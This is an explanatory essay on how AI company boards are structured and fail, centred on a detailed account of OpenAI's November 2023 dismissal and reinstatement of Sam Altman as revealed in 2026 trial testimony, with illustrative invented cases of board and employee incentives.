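# Governance failures at AI companies and what they show about board design

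## What boards do and the ways they fail

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who controls a company and who can hold those people to account. Most of it happens through the board of directors, a small group that sits between the shareholders and the chief executive. Several leading AI companies have unusual governance structures. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its business under a nonprofit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust with no financial stake choose most of its directors. The rocket and AI company SpaceX gave its founder, Elon Musk, enough votes to outvote everyone else. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders wanted boards that could keep to a mission when it conflicted with profit. OpenAI's design ran into trouble in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within a week.

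### Who sits on a board and what it decides

Anthropic, like many large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts "the business and affairs" of a corporation under its board. Shareholders vote on a few large matters, but Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that state law gives the board alone the authority to run the business. Unless a company's own documents require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum (the number who must attend for a vote to count), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can carry a vote. Boards also delegate work to committees, which may use nearly all the board's powers but cannot rewrite the bylaws, the company's internal rulebook.

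Shareholders elect the directors, ordinarily with one vote per share, and the holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. On a staggered board, only some of the seats, usually a third, come up for election each year, and shareholders need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove a director early unless the charter (the company's founding document) allows removal without one. The charter can also reserve seats for one class of shares, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

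Anthropic's design depends on that last permission. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of stock that elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the remaining board seats. Neither the Trust's stock nor the co-founders' share entitles its holder to any money.

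State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists long-term plans and the "hiring and firing of executive officers" among a board's decisions. In practice, directors initiate rather little. *What do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, gives a rare look at ordinary board work through the minutes of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. About 67% of the issues were supervisory. Management presented a single option on 99% of the issues, and the board disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. Still, directors asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took some initiative on 8.1%, and in 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted out of line with the chief executive. The sample is small (eleven companies according to Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, nine according to NBER's 2012 summary of the work, *What Do Boards Really Do?*),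 and boards of state-controlled firms may challenge management less than other boards do, or more.

Still, the pattern helps explain why appointing and removing the chief executive is a board's strongest power. Most directors are part-timers who see what management shows them and depend on the chief executive to carry out their instructions. Replacing the chief executive is the one big decision that does not require the chief executive's cooperation, and the possibility of being replaced gives the chief executive a reason to comply with the board's milder requests.

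A company can take this power away from its board, because Delaware law lets the bylaws prescribe how a company chooses its officers. SpaceX largely did this. Fortune (2026) reported that only holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk as chief executive, and that the arrangement gives him 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. The *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost), from officials who oversee public pension money in New York and California, objected that Musk would be "unfireable" without his own consent.

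### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and its purpose. A director breaches the duty of loyalty by steering a supply contract to her own firm on bad terms, for example, and the duty of care by voting for a merger without reading the papers. The State of Delaware calls the business judgment rule the centrepiece of its corporate law. Under this rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, however badly it turned out, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Delaware's courts treat the two duties very differently. They find a breach of the duty of care only when directors were grossly negligent, and a company's charter may free directors from paying damages even then, though never for disloyalty. So the threat of a lawsuit does little to make directors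 curious. Whether they find things out depends much more on who they are and what information reaches them.

An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material business tie to the company. A retired hospital manager could be an independent director of a chip maker, but the head of the chip maker's main supplier could not. Companies on the two big American exchanges, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, must generally have a majority of independent directors, according to a guide from the law firm Sidley. But the *New York Stock Exchange Listed Company Manual* leaves it to the board itself to determine that a director has "no material relationship with the listed company". An old friend of the chief executive can qualify if the other directors don't consider the friendship material.

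A parent organisation controls another company, its subsidiary. A nonprofit parent has no owners to collect the profits. The Lenfest Institute, for example, is a nonprofit that owns a for-profit newspaper, the Philadelphia Inquirer. Directors of a nonprofit have an extra duty, which an essay at Tufts University's Digital Planet calls obedience, to act in the interest of the organisation's mission. A parent can also control a subsidiary without owning most of its shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the company reorganised in October 2025. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board.

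OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. So is MPower Financing, a smaller company whose mission is to help international students attend American universities by lending to them. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a dispute over MPower, the Delaware judge Cook (2026) explained that directors of an ordinary company work for the shareholders and may consider other people only as a means of serving shareholders, while directors of a PBC must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit.

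This duty is easy to meet, so PBC status allows directors to serve a public purpose more than it requires them to. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy the duty if they were informed and disinterested and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A student whom MPower turned away could not sue. The plaintiffs in the MPower case, who owned nearly 30% of the common stock, objected to an emergency financing that would raise two lenders' stake from around 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Three disinterested directors with their own advisers had approved the financing, and Cook dismissed the claim. That dispute was about money, but the same protection covers decisions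 about the mission.

### Three kinds of failure

A leadership crisis is an open struggle over who runs a company, usually between the board and the chief executive. The best-known example in AI is the 2023 crisis at OpenAI.

An oversight failure occurs when a board doesn't learn of a serious danger or wrong in the company, or learns of it and doesn't act. For example, the directors of a drug maker might never hear that a medicine is damaging livers. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, directors must at least set up a reporting system for central risks and respond to its warnings.

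A mission failure is the loss or weakening of a purpose that the founders designed the company's structure to protect. For example, if a charity controls a newspaper in order to protect local reporting, it is a mission failure when the paper drops that reporting because national gossip sells better.

Some of these failures are easier to see than others. A leadership crisis makes headlines within hours, while an oversight failure can stay hidden for years, until someone gets hurt. A mission failure may have no clear date, because directors can give up an organisation's purpose through a series of compromises that each look reasonable. Any tally of board problems will therefore overrepresent leadership crises. Not every leadership crisis is a board failure, either. Directors who dismiss a chief executive for hiding a danger from them have done their job, even though an uproar follows.

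A remedy for one kind of failure can also make another more likely. Halden, an invented company, sells software for reading hospital scans. Its founder is chief executive and one of seven directors, and four votes are enough to dismiss the chief executive. After a public quarrel over strategy frightens customers, the shareholders amend the charter to require six votes, which means every director except the founder. The change stops the rumours, staff stay, and hospitals sign five-year contracts.

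In the third year, an engineer finds that the software misses one kind of tumour on one brand of scanner. The founder tells the board that a team is looking into a calibration issue. Two directors are not satisfied. Under the old rule, they needed two more votes to put the founder's job at risk, and the founder knew it. Now they need four. Pressing the founder would make every later meeting tense and probably change nothing, so they drop the matter. The board is failing at oversight, although Halden has had no leadership crisis since the amendment.

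Making a chief executive easy to remove also has drawbacks. A chief executive who can be dismissed by three votes at a thinly attended meeting has good reason to keep bad news off the agenda, while one who feels secure might report it sooner. Halden's story therefore does not prove that protected chief executives get weak oversight, but it does show why calm is a poor measure of whether a board works. Protecting the mission also involves a trade-off. If Halden's shareholders let a patients' charity choose the directors, the new directors would have no financial stake in sales, but they might also have little standing with the staff and investors whose cooperation they would need in a dispute.

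### How far the cases can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' boards comes from a handful of cases. These companies differ in their founders, funding and products as well as their boards, so it is hard to attribute an outcome to the board alone.

A bigger problem is that people choose to study boards that went wrong. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) examined the opposite bias, in which business books dwell on companies that survived and prospered, giving readers false beliefs about good management. When Denrell asked some "best practices" experts whether they had also studied failures, they said they hadn't, "because we're interested in success!" (Stanford GSB, 2004). Writing about board scandals has the same defect, except that it overrepresents failures.

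Suppose ten AI companies have had leadership crises, and at seven of them the founder held supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. If 30% of all AI companies have such founders, the shares look dangerous. If 70% do, the shares look irrelevant, and if 90% do, they look protective. Studying the ten crises, however closely, can't show which is the case, because it doesn't reveal how common such founders are among all AI companies.

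That count omits the quiet companies, whose boards leave little record. A director who talks a chief executive out of a reckless launch over the phone may leave none. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is hard to judge how well companies govern themselves because they are "not required to make very much public". A prospectus such as Anthropic's is useful for learning who holds which powers, but it cannot show how those people will behave under pressure.

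The people who do talk usually have something to protect. A dismissed executive wants their job or reputation back, directors worry about lawsuits, and investors have money at stake. Stokel-Walker notes that the dynamics behind OpenAI's dismissal of Altman are still in dispute three years later. Companies' descriptions of themselves need the same caution. OpenAI, for example, calls its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Charters, minutes and sworn testimony deserve more weight than interviews, and so do admissions that hurt the person making them.

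Individual cases can't establish how often a governance arrangement fails. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that an arrangement always works, and a well-documented case can show step by step how a formal power turned out to be weak in practice.

To show that an arrangement reduced instability, a researcher would therefore have to compare companies that have it with similar companies that don't, and choose both groups before looking at how they fared. The researcher would also have to consider why each company adopted the arrangement. A founder whom everyone already trusts may find it easy to obtain supervoting shares, in which case the trust explains both the shares and the stability. A change required by a new law is better evidence because the companies did not choose it. The arrangement must also have been tested, since a rule against dismissing the chief executive has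 had no effect yet at a company where no director wanted to do so. Minutes or testimony showing that directors backed down or settled a dispute because of the rule would be strong evidence. The researcher would also have to check for oversight and mission failures over the same years, or Halden would wrongly count as a success.

Leadership crises are rare, so it takes a long time to learn whether a new board arrangement prevents them. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of companies have a crisis in any given year. Ten companies with an arrangement that did nothing to prevent crises would still have about a 36% chance of all getting through five years without one (0.98^50). That chance falls below 5% only after about 150 company-years. OpenAI has had a nonprofit in control of a for-profit since 2019, which gives about seven company-years, including one crisis.

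## How OpenAI's board decided to dismiss Sam Altman

Four directors of OpenAI signed the document dismissing Sam Altman on Thursday 16 November 2023, and the company announced his dismissal the next day. For two years, outsiders had little information beyond a short press statement, leaks and a few interviews. Much more came out in April and May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business that enriched them. Most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath.

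The testimony is slanted, though. Musk owns a competing AI business and wanted the court to remove Altman, so his lawyers had a strong reason to focus on Altman's honesty. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called their case "character assassination" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). The case also centered on what happened to the charity, and nobody asked the jury to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

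Two of the main witnesses, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and former technology chief Mira Murati, now run their own AI companies. Sutskever also still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he said was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His criticism of Altman is more believable because he stood to lose money by damaging the company. His criticism of the board deserves weight because he was a member and voted with the majority.

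### A board of six

The directors who dismissed Altman sat on the board of OpenAI, Inc., the group's parent nonprofit. OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" in its announcement of the dismissal. The board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, the directors chose new directors themselves, so whoever held a majority could keep it by filling empty seats with allies.

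At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left in March. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer to run for president. Three of the remaining six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

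The departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) in October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces long parts of it. He said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but he objected to the word "planning" because replacing him had not seemed feasible. He was waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". According to Reuters, he testified at trial that he had gathered evidence for the board for about a year. That fits poorly with the deposition, in which he said the directors asked him for screenshots only after he had raised his concerns with them. My best reading is that he thought about replacing Altman for a year and collected the material late.

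Four directors signed the decision to dismiss Altman, the minimum needed for a majority on the six-member board. A nine-member board would have needed five. Any one of the four could have prevented the dismissal by voting the other way, and Sutskever did change sides on the Monday after the announcement.

Meanwhile, the directors could not agree on whom to add. Willison (2023) quoted the pseudonymous essayist Gwern's explanation that everyone on the board understood the next appointment might decide who controlled it. Gwern thought Altman's attempt to remove Toner was also about control of the board. This is an outsider's inference, though the testimony supports part of it.

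The attempt to remove Toner followed a paper she co-published in October 2023, which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman was furious and started lying to other directors to push her out. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. If removing a director took a majority of the six, McCauley's supposed view would have mattered a great deal, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together had three votes and needed one more.

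Sutskever's evidence complicates Toner's story because he, like Altman, thought she had overstepped. He considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and at least once he told Altman or others that he supported her leaving. That support is hard to reconcile with his hope for a board that would replace Altman, since he needed Toner's vote. He may have been hiding his intentions from Altman, or he may not have been counting votes as carefully as Gwern supposed the directors were.

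### The memo and the vote

Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, not a single event, led to the dismissal, and that the process started when Sutskever approached her (Fortune, 2026). He then spoke with all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever put together a 52-page memo.

Sutskever wrote on the first page of his memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

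Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, including one of texts between Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had checked each item in the memo. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, based on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. That claim came from Murati too, and he did not ask Brockman about it because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

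He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had, and he recalled no discussion among them about doing so. By 2025 he had concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

A serious weakness of the memo is that on many points it was Murati's account of events, written up by another executive who believed her. But the memo still had some value, because a screenshot of a message that Altman sent is evidence of what he wrote, whoever passed it on. The directors had also dealt with Altman and spoken to Murati themselves.

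In March 2024, before the trial, the New York Times reporter Isaac (2024) wrote that Murati had gone to the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before the dismissal. The trial confirmed this and showed that her role was larger. According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Field also described a document from September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, in which Murati complained to Altman that "constant panic" over projects and people produced "chaos and churn".

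It is less clear what Murati wanted done about them. She testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her saying that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. This is hard to reconcile with her texts from that weekend. Early on the Monday, she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Perhaps she found those reasons inadequate. Toner gave a harsher explanation, that Murati held back until she knew which way the wind was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

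Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the termination on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman, who had no part in the decision, posted his account on X the following evening. He wrote that Murati had learned of the decision on Thursday night and that Altman found out on a video call at noon on Friday. About twenty minutes later, the directors called Brockman and told him he was losing his board seat but could keep his job.

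OpenAI's announcement went out at about the same time. The only reason it gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. Some later reports have confused this accusation with the harsher one in Sutskever's memo, which the directors had read but the public had not seen. Luciano-Adams, for example, wrote that the directors cited a "consistent pattern of lying" at the time, but that phrase comes from the memo.

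They also wrote that the decision followed "a deliberative review process". Sutskever's testimony contradicts that claim, or at least greatly weakens it. He called the process rushed, and when Eddy asked why, he said the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

### What the directors say they were not told

McCauley testified that the directors had a mandate to oversee the for-profit company beneath them and depended mainly on information from its leaders to do so. She said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Directors of an ordinary company who distrust the chief executive can at least look at the profits, but OpenAI's directors had no comparable way to check whether the company was keeping to its mission.

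The best-supported complaint is that Altman did not tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of the launch from Twitter, and she repeated under oath that they heard through social media, the Daily Journal reported. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. McCauley agreed that Altman had not told the board. Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis has close ties to Musk and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner and McCauley gave similar accounts.

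Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two directors who joined after the crisis, replied for OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair explanation of why Altman might not have seen the release as a matter for the board, but they didn't dispute that he failed to mention it. The release also came a year before the dismissal, so this complaint can only have been one of several.

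The second complaint is about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of earlier reporting, describes how the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, which meant OpenAI's investors would not receive its profits. Altman replied that he did not benefit from it. Even if that is true, the directors were responsible for policing conflicts of interest and could hardly do that for a fund whose ownership they did not know about.

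The remaining complaints concern safety reviews. OpenAI had an internal committee, the deployment safety board, that examined new models before release. Toner was unimpressed by its methods, though by her account in Lopatto (2026) they became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Still, it was the main check the directors could ask about. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

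Murati testified at the trial that Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the committee, and that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Sutskever had put the episode in his memo, but when Eddy asked him whether the model had gone through the committee, he said he didn't know. He also said he now realised he had not known whether Altman favoured or opposed a review. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported.

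Murati's allegation rests on her own sworn testimony, and Sutskever's memo provides no independent evidence for it. If she is right, Altman misled a senior colleague about a safety procedure, whether or not the model was dangerous.

Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt badly about "the misunderstandings". He attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

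The four witnesses agree closely on what Altman did and did not tell people, and his answers are mostly about his reasons. Outsiders can't easily judge his intent. But intent may matter less to a board than to a court, because directors who keep learning important facts by accident can't do their job, even if the chief executive is merely careless.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, executives and advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Its lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust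 between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

They criticized how the directors handled the dismissal. The old board had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval. On the same day, OpenAI announced that Altman would return to the board and that three new directors would join it.

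Both sides could find support in this. The phrase "did not mandate removal" does not by itself clear Altman, because very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him. "Broad discretion" means that the directors were entitled to dismiss him, but leaves open whether they had good enough reason. The finding on safety is also narrower than it looks. The directors' complaint was that Altman had misinformed them about safety procedures, which is both a loss of trust and a safety concern, so nobody at the trial needed to show that they thought a product was dangerous.

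The bigger problem is that OpenAI released only the summary of WilmerHale's review. In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley objected that the company had given few specifics to justify the conclusions and had not made the report available to employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers replied that both women had given ample input to the review and that the committee had considered it carefully. Their reply did not address the objection, because readers still could not see which allegations WilmerHale had examined, which it had confirmed, or how it had assessed Altman's explanations.

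The trial also did not settle how good the investigation was. Sutskever confirmed that investigators had interviewed him and said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but he considered himself too removed from the process to judge its integrity. The testimony does support the criticism that the old board acted hastily, which both a director who voted for the dismissal and the firm hired by the new board have made.

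### What a prepared board would have done

The directors moved fast and told few people because they had no votes to spare and believed that Altman would break up their majority if he heard of the plan. But secrecy made it harder to test the evidence and prepare for the aftermath, because anyone they asked for help might talk.

A prepared board would have had the memo checked first. An outside lawyer could have interviewed Lightcap, Kwon and the other people named in it within a week or two. If the directors thought Altman would interfere, they could have put him on leave while the lawyer worked and heard his side before a final vote. Leave would also have caused controversy, but the directors could have defended it without proving anything, and they could have kept their seats if they reversed it.

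The board had planned little for the succession beyond choosing Murati. The directors' announcement of the dismissal promised "a seamless transition" under her. But according to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to it. She was also an awkward choice because she was the main source of the evidence against Altman. Within days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

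Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A board with a succession plan would not have been considering a merger with a competitor on the second day. Before the vote, it would have secured a candidate's firm agreement to serve, settled what that person would tell the staff, and found a second candidate in case the first withdrew.

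Little is known about the legal advice the directors received. Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that almost no one knew in advance except the directors' legal team, so they evidently had lawyers, but what those lawyers recommended has not become public. After the announcement, a lawyer for the company pressured the directors by arguing that they would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. Toner described this as an intimidation tactic and answered that OpenAI's mission came first (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). A company's lawyer represents the company, not its individual directors, so the directors needed their own legal opinion on this question before the vote, preferably in writing so that they could show it to anyone who raised the threat.

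The directors then shared very little of their evidence. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told them to explain the dismissal or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. On the Sunday the board said in another statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but again gave no example.

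The directors may have been protecting Murati and others who had confided in them. But they knew of the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund at first hand, so they could have described both without exposing anyone. A page of such examples would not have persuaded everybody, but it would have given employees something to weigh against the rumour that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff about an "evil coup". McCauley said this rumour had reached the directors.

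Partners and investors got no useful notice either. The directors had the right to act without Microsoft, but OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. The dismissal also coincided with a planned sale of employees' shares, which gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back. A prepared board would have called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, shortly before the announcement to give him the reasons and the name of a committed successor. It would also have told employees what would happen to their share sale. Nadella might still have sided with Altman, but he would have had less reason to assume that the directors had no plan.

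The board prepared little defence of its decision, probably in large part because it expected employees to be indifferent. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". But over 90% of staff rebelled, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), and Altman was back within days.

### Bad reasons, bad execution or a weak board

The case that the directors had bad reasons rests on the hearsay in the memo, Altman's denials, and the account of Murati, who called her concerns "completely management related" and says she wanted him to stay. If the board dismissed a successful chief executive over secondhand accounts of office politics, it made a poor decision, even if a lawful one.

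The directors' complaints about ChatGPT, the startup fund and the approvals of GPT-4 features did not depend on Murati or on the memo. McCauley testified about "repeated crisis events" and resistance to oversight, and Toner about manipulation of the board's processes. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from one. Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000, by his own estimate, and he was assuming that its version of the facts was true. But the principle is not controversial, and the directors' case did not depend on all of Musk's version being right. They had enough reason to lose confidence in Altman, but it is much more doubtful that they had enough to dismiss him at once, without first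 confronting him and demanding changes.

The evidence is strongest that the board carried out the dismissal poorly, as Sutskever's account, WilmerHale's review and the events of that weekend all indicate. Nobody can know whether a better-run dismissal would have lasted. Altman said in 2024 that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. A board that had checked its evidence and secured a successor might have met the same resistance from staff and investors, even with a stronger case.

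The third explanation, that the board was too small and divided to do the job, is partly convincing. The two sides' distrust kept seats empty, a majority of exactly four encouraged secrecy, and Sutskever had dealt with Toner and McCauley only infrequently during 2023 before he brought them his concerns. When he changed his mind, the majority was gone. But a larger board might not have dismissed Altman at all. Sutskever said the dismissal was not feasible until directors friendly to Altman had left. Hoffman, for instance, also sat on Microsoft's board and could have told his colleagues how Nadella was likely to react. But he was a longtime ally of Altman's, and if he had stayed, the four might never have had their majority.

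## How staff and investors reversed the dismissal

The directors agreed to take Altman back because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. No court had overturned the vote to dismiss him, and no rule required the directors to reinstate him.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Murati took over as interim chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, and Brockman chose to leave with Altman. Microsoft's Nadella asked directors for specifics about their decision and got no clear answers. It was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he told the court at the 2026 trial, according to Courthouse News. He testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire the two men and much of OpenAI's staff, The American Bazaar reported. He wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor or joining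 Google or Musk's xAI.

Over the weekend the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, although Fortune (2023) reported that both were still willing to return to OpenAI if the directors responsible resigned. Shear did little to defend the board. In a statement carried by PYMNTS, he said one of his main objectives was to investigate the process behind the dismissal, which had "seriously damaged our trust".

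The staff letter began circulating on Monday. Its signatories said they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported a count of 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. Murati and Sutskever were among the signatories.

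Sutskever was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. When he changed sides, the other three, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, still outnumbered him because Altman and Brockman had lost their seats. Legally, those three could have stayed on the board for as long as they liked.

They settled late on Tuesday. Altman got his job back, but he did not regain his board seat until the following March. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined it (MacLellan, 2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*). D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, was the only one of the six previous directors to keep a seat, although the staff had demanded that every director leave.

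Microsoft influenced the choice of new directors, despite having no board seat. Nadella acknowledged internal messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, according to California Insider.

### What made the threat credible

Threatening to resign is easy, and a board can ignore the threat if it expects most staff to stay. By Monday, the threat at OpenAI was harder to ignore because staff had another employer waiting, stood to lose money by staying, and expected their colleagues to leave too.

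Employees stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy stock at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which was about three times its valuation in April, according to HRKatha. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the deal was in its final stages. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told reporters that they expected the sale to be cancelled or the price to be lower (The Loadstar reproduced the account). *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was back on after Altman's return, for up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more.

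Maya, an invented engineer, has shares that would fetch $1 million at the planned price. In this simplified example, she forfeits them if she quits, and her salary would be the same anywhere. If Altman stays out, she expects the shares to be worth $600,000 if most of her colleagues remain and $100,000 if most leave. If *p* is her estimate of the chance of a mass departure, staying is worth $600,000 × (1 − *p*) + $100,000 × *p*, or $600,000 − $500,000*p*. She leaves if another job offers her more than that.

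| Maya's alternative | Value of new stock | She leaves if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a job on her own | $300,000 | 60% |
| A Microsoft job with some new stock | $500,000 | 20% |
| A Microsoft job that replaces her shares in full | $1,000,000 | 0% (she leaves regardless) |

Without an offer from Microsoft, Maya needs to be fairly confident that everyone else is leaving. With a modest offer, a one-in-five chance that they will leave is nearly enough. Her colleagues have the same offer, which gives her reason to raise her estimate of that chance, *p*, before she sees any signatures. If Microsoft replaces her shares in full, her decision no longer depends on what she expects anyone else to do.

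Microsoft seems to have planned something close to what the last row describes. It meant to take over the equity stakes of employees who joined it, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. Nadella testified that Microsoft estimated that bringing people over would cost nearly $25 billion, almost twice what it had committed to OpenAI. It is unclear how many employees knew about the equity plan on Monday. The part of the letter that Fortune quoted mentions only "positions for all OpenAI employees".

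The count of signatures probably overstates how many people would have left. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", which committed them to nothing. Maya would gain from signing even if she did not intend to leave, because Altman's return would restore the value of her shares to $1 million. By Monday afternoon it was also safer to sign than not to. The board could hardly punish 700 people, but an employee who had refused might have been in an awkward position if Altman came back.

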